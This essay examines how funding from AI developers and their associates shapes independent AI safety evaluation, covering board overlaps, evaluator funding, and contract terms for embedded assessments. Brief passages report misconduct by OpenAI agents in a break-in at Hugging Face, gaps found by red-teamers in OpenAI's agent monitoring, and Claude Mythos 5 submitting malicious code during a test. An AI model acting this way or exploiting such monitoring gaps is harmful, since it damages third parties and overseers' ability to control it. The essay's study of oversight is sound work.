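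If the foundation keeps approving grants at its 2026 pace, it will commit about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of what it owned at the end of 2025. It could lose half its wealth and still afford those grants for decades, so a shortage of money is unlikely to stop it from funding research that might hurt OpenAI. Its directors may have larger plans that depend on its OpenAI shares, but their other loyalties are a more immediate concern.

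### Nine directors on two boards

The foundation also legally controls OpenAI. Ward (2026) notes in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* that the foundation kept this control when the operating company became a public benefit corporation. The foundation's stake is only about 26%, so its control must come from something other than a majority of the shares.

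The best argument for this arrangement is that the OpenAI Foundation controls the company. If the foundation learns of a danger, it can make the company act, whereas an ordinary charity can publish a report and hope the company reads it. A spokesperson has said the foundation's holdings will support its mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity.

Critics doubt that the foundation would use its power against the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They have to put the charity's mission first when acting for the foundation, but must also consider investors when acting for the company. The other two directors would need to persuade four of the nine to win a majority for slowing the company down.

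Some directors also have personal interests. According to documents the critics cite from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The shares create a conflict of interest for two people who help run the charity, but they do not show that either man influenced the contract.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring but allowed it on conditions. California's agreement with OpenAI left the nonprofit in control and required it to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The nonprofit also had to appoint, within a year, one more director who was not on the company's board. The regulators so accepted that most directors would serve on both boards, and relied on legal duties and a specialised committee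 to protect the mission.

A defender of the overlap could add that shared directors already know the company's plans, whereas a separate board would depend on what managers chose to tell it. The conditions also haven't stopped California from acting. In September its attorney general's office announced an investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face, and in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported, the state sued OpenAI.

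The foundation met the condition about its board on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He became the second director, after Zico Kolter, to serve only the nonprofit. The critics call the appointment the "bare minimum" and suspect that OpenAI made it for publicity, since it came soon after the Hugging Face incident.

The foundation made the minimum of one appointment, but its choice of Christiano went further than the agreement required. It could have chosen a banker with no known views on AI risk. In July, OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. As a safety researcher, Christiano can recognise a weak answer from management and object to it, though he cannot outvote the nine directors who serve on both boards.

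The committee may be the weaker protection. In November 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition questioned whether a few part-time directors could oversee the company's safety work. According to the critics, OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, the fourth safety team to close in about two years. The committee may now have fewer specialists inside the company to consult.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

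A charity controls OpenAI, whereas Anthropic will own its fund. Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company instead of a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic's main example is help for workers harmed by AI's effects on the labour market. The fund may never become an important source of money for safety research.

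The plan to add shares as Anthropic grows makes the fund more sensitive to the company's value than an ordinary shareholder would be. Suppose the company starts at a value of 100, so the fund's 5% is worth 5. If the value rises to 150 and the board adds the extra 2%, the fund will own 7% of 150, or 10.5. If bad news holds the value at 140 and the board adds no shares, the fund will own 5% of 140, or 7. The company would be worth 7% less in the second case, but the fund would be worth a third less. The board could avoid such a sharp difference because it has discretion over the additions.

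Much therefore depends on who sits on Anthropic's board. According to the *S-1* Anthropic filed before listing its shares, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The company intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in its success. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that existing trustees choose new ones.

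This gives the fund some protection that the OpenAI Foundation lacks, because people with nothing to gain from a higher share price choose most of the directors who oversee it. But the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which looked to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors also have a business to run, and ABC News warned in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the listing would bring new pressure for profit.

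If the proposal for the fund goes to an ordinary stockholder vote after the listing, the founders have enough votes to pass it on their own, even if outside investors would prefer to keep the 5%.

Anthropic has promised that the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. That rules out the most obvious political use of the fund, but Anthropic can still make political donations from its own budget, as it did when it gave $40 million to Public First Action. The fund could also support nonprofits that later comment on proposed laws, a pattern that Bertrand and colleagues found in corporate giving generally.

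Three days after the announcement, Ward (2026), in *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, listed what Anthropic had not disclosed:

- who would oversee the fund;
- who would receive the money, and when;
- what baseline the company's value had to exceed before the board could add shares.

Anthropic promised to publish more about governance and the valuation milestones in the following months, along with a public benefit report.

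These promises matter more because of the fund's legal form. Ward cites an Associated Press report that limited liability companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations. The public knows what the OpenAI Foundation owned and gave away in 2025 because the foundation had to file a tax return, which the New York Times obtained. Anthropic's fund may never have to file a similar document, so outsiders may have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

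The founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which is probably a much larger commitment. Anthropic also matches the shares its employees pledge, and about half of employees take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company says that these pledges and the fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

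A nonprofit that hopes for some of this money has a reason to want Anthropic's value to keep rising, even if it has never received anything from the company.

### Coefficient Giving and the evaluators

Some organisations that check AI companies take no money from those companies but rely on donors with ties to them. The largest such donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

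*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a June 2026 newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving has supplied 30% to 40% of all tracked money for AI safety research, or about $336 million since 2017. This estimate calls for caution, because the article later gives the same $336 million as the organisation's spending on all causes since 2011. It also says the Anthropic founders' pledge, which it values at $37.8 billion, is about seven times that amount, when it would be more than 110 times. Coefficient Giving is clearly a dominant funder, and has written that the field needs more donors, but its exact share is uncertain.

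Its closest link to Anthropic is its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, but objected that no rule would prevent such influence. However, a co-founder who has left an organisation may have little say in its decisions.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has now listed. Berger's figure is a projection for all causes, and much of the money may go to work unrelated to AI. But even 1% of it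 would be $400 million a year, more than the article estimates Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in nearly a decade.

The evaluators depend on this money to different degrees:

| Evaluator | What it does | Known sources of money | Ties that could affect its judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Tests whether companies' safety methods work | About $25 million from Open Philanthropy by mid-2026, and a grant of $36 million from Coefficient Giving | One dominant donor |
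| METR | Tests advanced models, including some before release | Pew Charitable Trusts and several other foundations | Needs companies' permission to test unreleased models |
| SaferAI | Rates twelve companies on how they manage risk | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and observes its board meetings |

Redwood's accounts show how financially vulnerable a small evaluator can be. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million that year. The drop may reflect accounting rather than the loss of a donor, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year. But an organisation that receives most of its money in a few large grants has to think about the next one long before the last one runs out. A bigger grant can relieve that pressure. At Redwood's 2024 rate of spending,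 $36 million would last 12 years.

METR instead sought donors outside the usual network. Its predecessor had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Having several donors makes losing one less damaging, but METR cannot replace the companies' cooperation. Only OpenAI can let METR test an unreleased OpenAI model, and no law requires it to.

SaferAI has the most direct tie to a company it rates. Its main funder gains when Anthropic prospers, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its rating method. SaferAI has published no policy on conflicts of interest, according to the article. Its ratings consistently place Anthropic first, but it has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The article describes SaferAI's criticisms as specific and substantive.

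The lower scores are some evidence of independence, but they probably did Anthropic little harm, because customers and regulators who compare companies will notice that it came first. A better test would be whether SaferAI moved Anthropic below a competitor when the evidence justified it.

### What critical findings can prove

METR and Redwood have shown that they will criticise a company that gives them access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in both groups to investigate, and METR's report described misconduct by hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

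That report was a weak test of the evaluators' independence. The public already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI had a reason to invite credible investigators and little hope of a flattering result. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published later, in October, is better evidence. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the systems for three weeks and found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents, including some training that it had not monitored at all. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these gaps without the company's help, so the evaluators could have spared OpenAI embarrassment by leaving them out.

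These reports cannot settle the doubts about Coefficient Giving, because its ties are to Anthropic. A donor who wanted Anthropic to do well would not object to criticism of Anthropic's main competitor. To find out whether the donor's ties matter, readers would have to compare the same evaluators' findings about similar faults at the two companies.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. The institute published this harsh finding even though Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to the Alignment Project, which it runs. The British government could keep the institute open if both companies withdrew, whereas Redwood would struggle without its main donor.

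### Questions that nobody asks

Published criticism is evidence that an evaluator will report what it finds, but not that it investigates every question it should. Suppose an evaluator could study 20 questions about a developer, five of which might lead to the conclusion that the developer should stop building larger models. The evaluator drops those five, studies the other 15 and publishes damaging answers to six. Readers who don't know about the dropped questions will see that 40% of its reports embarrassed the developer and reasonably conclude that the evaluator is not afraid to criticise.

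The evaluator may have dropped these questions because they were too hard or because its staff sincerely thought others more urgent, rather than out of fear. A donor can produce the same result by funding evaluators who already hold that view, which is another case of industrial selection. The essay *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises, makes this argument about the whole field. It says that people motivated by effective altruism join AI companies, grow rich and fund safety groups. Groups whose work is compatible with the companies' survival then find it easier to raise money, though nobody planned this.

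The article also quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a safety organisation that asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and did not get it. He described a field with "effectively one big funder" and thought the field neglected the work it most needed. He is not a neutral source, since his application was rejected, and the proposal may have been weaker than others. His account still shows why concentration matters, because a single refusal can end an unusual idea that would have ten chances of support if there were ten funders of similar size.

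Researchers could look for neglected questions by comparing what evaluators with different donors study. If government-funded institutes often studied a danger that groups with ties to Anthropic ignored, the difference would deserve an explanation. The comparison would miss any question that all of them avoided, perhaps because they all needed the same companies' permission to study it.

Newsrooms can ask some of these questions without a company's permission. The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing, and the San Francisco Standard revealed who had paid for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. But newsrooms received some of the foundation's unrestricted grants in October 2026. That month, Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, warned about OpenAI funding newsrooms.

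The average grant could pay several local reporters for a year. Many local papers are short of money, and those reporters could uncover a great deal that has nothing to do with AI. But some of their best stories might be about AI, such as a school buying chatbots or a town deciding whether to allow a data centre. An editor who hopes to renew the grant might give such a story to a less experienced reporter, or never assign it. Readers might not notice, because every article the paper did print could still be accurate.

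## Which safeguards make such funding more trustworthy

Editors and researchers who take a developer's money cannot prove that it had no effect on what they publish. But funders and recipients can agree on safeguards that make such an effect less likely or easier to notice. The weakest is disclosing who paid. A stronger one is writing the recipient's freedom into the contract, and the strongest is letting someone other than the funder decide where the money goes. These safeguards protect the independence of the work, but they are not evidence that the funding reduced harm.

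### Disclosure

In 2026, a group of philosophers published an open letter asking their field's journals to make authors disclose ties to AI companies. More than 150 people signed it within days. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about the letter, defends this request against the objection that a sound argument stays sound whoever paid for it. Readers can check the argument, but they cannot see which questions the philosopher avoided or why a strong objection got only two sentences. The essay also argues that parts of the letter go too far, such as its call for authors to disclose close personal relationships with company employees.

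A disclosure that states only an author's employer leaves readers to guess what the tie might have affected. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set a better example in *AI Security Priorities*. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. They name the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including standards for red-teaming, and disclose that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings. Readers can therefore look more carefully at the list of the most cost-effective priorities, where red-teaming standards came second. However, the disclosure does not discuss another author's employment at Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products.

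The policy institute RAND, which employs some of the authors, gave the statement to the paper's peer reviewers and asked them whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors' businesses. Gekker and colleagues cite research suggesting that such warnings make reviewers scrutinise papers more closely. But in a large randomised trial, reported by Leslie John and colleagues in the BMJ in 2019, reviewers at a medical journal rated papers almost identically whether or not they saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. RAND's reviewers also had specific questions to answer, which may work better than a statement alone.

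Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), students estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The estimators who knew trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who did not know.

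Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

In the coin-guessing experiment, the student advisers had no reputation to protect, and the estimators could not get a second opinion. Advisers may also behave better if they can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they could.

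Disclosure is most useful to people who can act on it. At least two groups left the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI paid for it, and they could have declined to join if the coalition had told them beforehand. Disclosure therefore helps mainly in judging whether a gift buys influence. It gives readers a reason to check a finding, but it does not make the finding more reliable or reveal which studies a company chose not to fund.

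### Contract terms

A contract can prevent a funder from suppressing results or give it the power to do so. In the late 1980s, the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. Dong found that the drugs worked equally well, but the contract required the company's written consent for publication, and the study did not appear until 1997. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers' development have looser terms, which encourage publication but don't require it.

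Evaluators who work inside a company need access to information as well as the right to publish, because the company controls what they can see. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later by the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

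OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November, were more modest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms that this nonprofit research laboratory accepted:

- Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desks.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
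- Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and may ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce decides its own conclusions, but OpenAI and the foundation that controls it settle disputes about how much evidence the public may see. The committee still receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

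Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a somewhat stronger promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to reveal a problem that nobody wrote down.

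The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. As GovAI points out, the risks of advanced models depend on how developers use them internally. If Transluce found a fault so bad that OpenAI never released the model, the committee would hear about it but the public would not.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable, since attackers could exploit a fault that OpenAI had not yet fixed. But the delay needs a fixed end, or the company could use it to block publication indefinitely.

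Even a strong right to publish is of little use to evaluators without enough access to reach a conclusion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Huo that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. METR's terms give it more freedom by letting it set its own priorities, but only for one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward).

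By December, Apollo was publicly complaining that OpenAI had limited its access. It had planned to spend four months examining training, testing and internal use, but its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. An inconclusive report would do OpenAI little damage, and people who read only the headline might still see the pilot as a sign of openness.

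The complaint is also evidence that an evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is an effective safeguard. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. Without it, the public might have learned of the restrictions only from the final report, or not at all.

Contracts can also impose a waiting period before an evaluator may join the company it assessed, since an evaluator who hopes to work there soon has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI includes such "cool off periods" in its rules for embedded assessments. These periods make it harder to recruit evaluators, because people with the right skills are scarce and many of them might want to work for a developer later. They also don't address a larger temptation, the possibility that the company will buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report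 that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of the four organisations in the pilot, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

Good funding terms make findings more reliable and make it harder for a company to buy silence, but they do less to ensure that the problems studied are well chosen. For example, OpenAI still chose the four organisations and agreed to the scope of each assessment.

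### Separating the payer from the chooser

Holman and Bruner's simulation showed that a company can bias a field through its choice of researchers, even if it gives each of them a perfect contract. The remedy is for someone other than the company to choose the researchers.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate any that worked with only one company. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest developers at the time. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron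 collapsed.

The proposal would also create work for evaluators, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which might have qualified for the money. Gekker and colleagues' disclosure would have included this kind of tie, though it is no reason to reject the plan.

A common fund financed entirely by AI developers could probably be trusted to examine any one company's product, because rivals have no reason to protect one another from an embarrassing test result. But all of them would lose from a finding that the whole industry should slow down. If the developers could cut their contributions at will, the fund's managers would have a reason to avoid studying whether a slowdown is needed.

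Matias and Epps support a larger commitment, an idea they credit to the sociologist Alondra Nelson: developers would reserve 3 to 5% of their annual research budgets for independent safety research. The model is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, whose leaders set aside the same share in 1990 to study its ethical, legal and social effects. A developer with a research budget of $5 billion would reserve $150 million to $250 million a year. The $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project would meet the 3% minimum only for a developer with a research budget of $250 million or less.

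With a fixed percentage, the company no longer decides each year whether to fund safety research, but the percentage does not determine who spends the money. Even in the publicly funded Human Genome Project, Matias and Epps write, such research kept up with new risks only when researchers were free to challenge the genetics establishment. A developer could meet its 5% target by funding friendly researchers or relabelling work it already paid for. It could also drop a voluntary promise in a bad year.

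A levy required by law would be harder to escape. Since 2005, Italy's drug regulator has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend on promotion to doctors and has used the money for independent research, including studies with little commercial appeal.

### Two institutes with industry money

The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980 to study air pollution, shows how much the source of the money and the choice of questions can matter. It received half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from vehicle makers, and its board is independent of both. One committee of scientists oversees the choice of research, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit its sponsors. It takes no position on what the law should be.

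The institute's best-known test came from the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. When the EPA relied on this research to propose stricter limits on fine particles, industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it asked the institute to arrange an independent check.

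The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and arranged for it to see the records. In 2000, the team reported that the data were of good quality and that its own estimate was 28%. The link between pollution and death generally held up when the team analysed the data in many other ways, though it was weaker among people with more education. The vehicle makers had helped pay for a result that supported stricter rules on pollution. Some opponents remained unconvinced, and a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the data in 2013.

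Philip Morris International, which makes cigarettes, promised the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for 12 years when the foundation began in 2017. The foundation's president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and its rules barred the company from influencing its research. The World Health Organization still advised governments not to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not accept its money.

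The foundation's formal independence did not help much because all its money came from Philip Morris International, which was still selling cigarettes. The foundation's work included research on moving smokers to less harmful products, a market the company was entering with its heated tobacco device, IQOS. In 2018 the foundation spent more on communications than on research grants, according to its tax return. The funding agreement ended in 2023, and the foundation later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

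None of this proves that the foundation's studies were wrong, and smokers who cannot quit may well benefit from a less harmful product. Any organisation funded by tobacco companies would also have struggled to win trust because of those companies' record of deception. The vehicle industry had a better reputation, so design does not fully explain the difference between the two organisations.

The Health Effects Institute's two sponsors wanted different answers, so each would have been alarmed by a bias that favored the other. A developer could copy this advantage. Among the AI funds, the Alignment Project comes closest, but its public, charitable and corporate funders mostly share the goal of finding better ways to control AI. A closer equivalent would be a fund financed equally by developers and their insurers, with the power to examine a disputed harm and access to the developer's records.

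### What the safeguards cost

Rules take time: Krewski's team needed about three years, whereas leading AI developers now replace their models within months. A result that arrives after a model is retired may still help with its successor, but it cannot protect the people who used the earlier model. Paperwork also burdens small projects most. A researcher with a $5,000 grant needs a clear right to publish, but a separate review committee could cost more than the research.

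Refusing a developer's money can leave useful work undone. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support all the evaluators that AI needs. Transluce can decline payment from OpenAI because it has other funding, but a university team with no other offer may have to abandon its study. Such a team would usually do better to accept the money on good terms if others could easily check its findings. The case for refusing is stronger when readers would have to take the findings on trust, or when people the team needs to interview would not talk to anyone who takes company money.

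Other funders have interests of their own. The EPA wanted support for its proposed limits, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to avoid driving them away. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay that discloses support from the John Templeton Foundation, argues that private foundations can distort research more than AI companies do. It cites the Mellon Foundation, which decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. Some academics said they had changed their projects to fit. Disclosure does little about this kind of bias, because colleagues who share the foundation's outlook see nothing to correct for.

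Critics of company funding cannot assume that public or charitable funders are neutral. Having several funders with different interests is safer than looking for one that has no interests in the outcome.

### Seven questions to ask of a gift

1. Do the people who rely on the work know who paid for it, and how much?
2. Who decides which projects or questions get the money?
3. Can the recipient publish without the funder's consent?
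4. Can outsiders check the findings?
5. Could the recipient afford to lose this funder?
6. Could the work produce evidence against the funder's own product?
7. Will anyone measure whether harm has fallen?

The table applies them to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's research grants on teenagers' development, and the Youth AI Safety Institute.

| Question | Project Glasswing | Teen development grants | Youth AI Safety Institute |
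|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Funder and sum | Both public | Funder and total public | Funders public, sums not |
| 2. Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI | The institute |
| 3. Publication | Maintainers can publish their fixes | Encouraged, not required | The institute decides |
| 4. Outside checks | Easy for a single flaw, harder for the totals | Hard without OpenAI's usage records | Easier once the tests are open-source |
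| 5. Losing the funder | Large companies could cope | Depends on the team | Unknown |
| 6. Evidence against the product | Unlikely, since it examines other software | Possible | Likely, since it tests funders' products |
| 7. Harm measured | Fixes counted, attacks prevented not | Too early | Too early |

Adding up the answers into a score would be misleading, because how much each one matters depends on the work being funded. OpenAI's choice of who studies teenagers matters more than Anthropic's choice of Glasswing's partners, because reports of software flaws are easier to check than findings about teenagers. OpenAI could make its next round of grants more trustworthy at almost no cost by requiring grantees to publish their findings.
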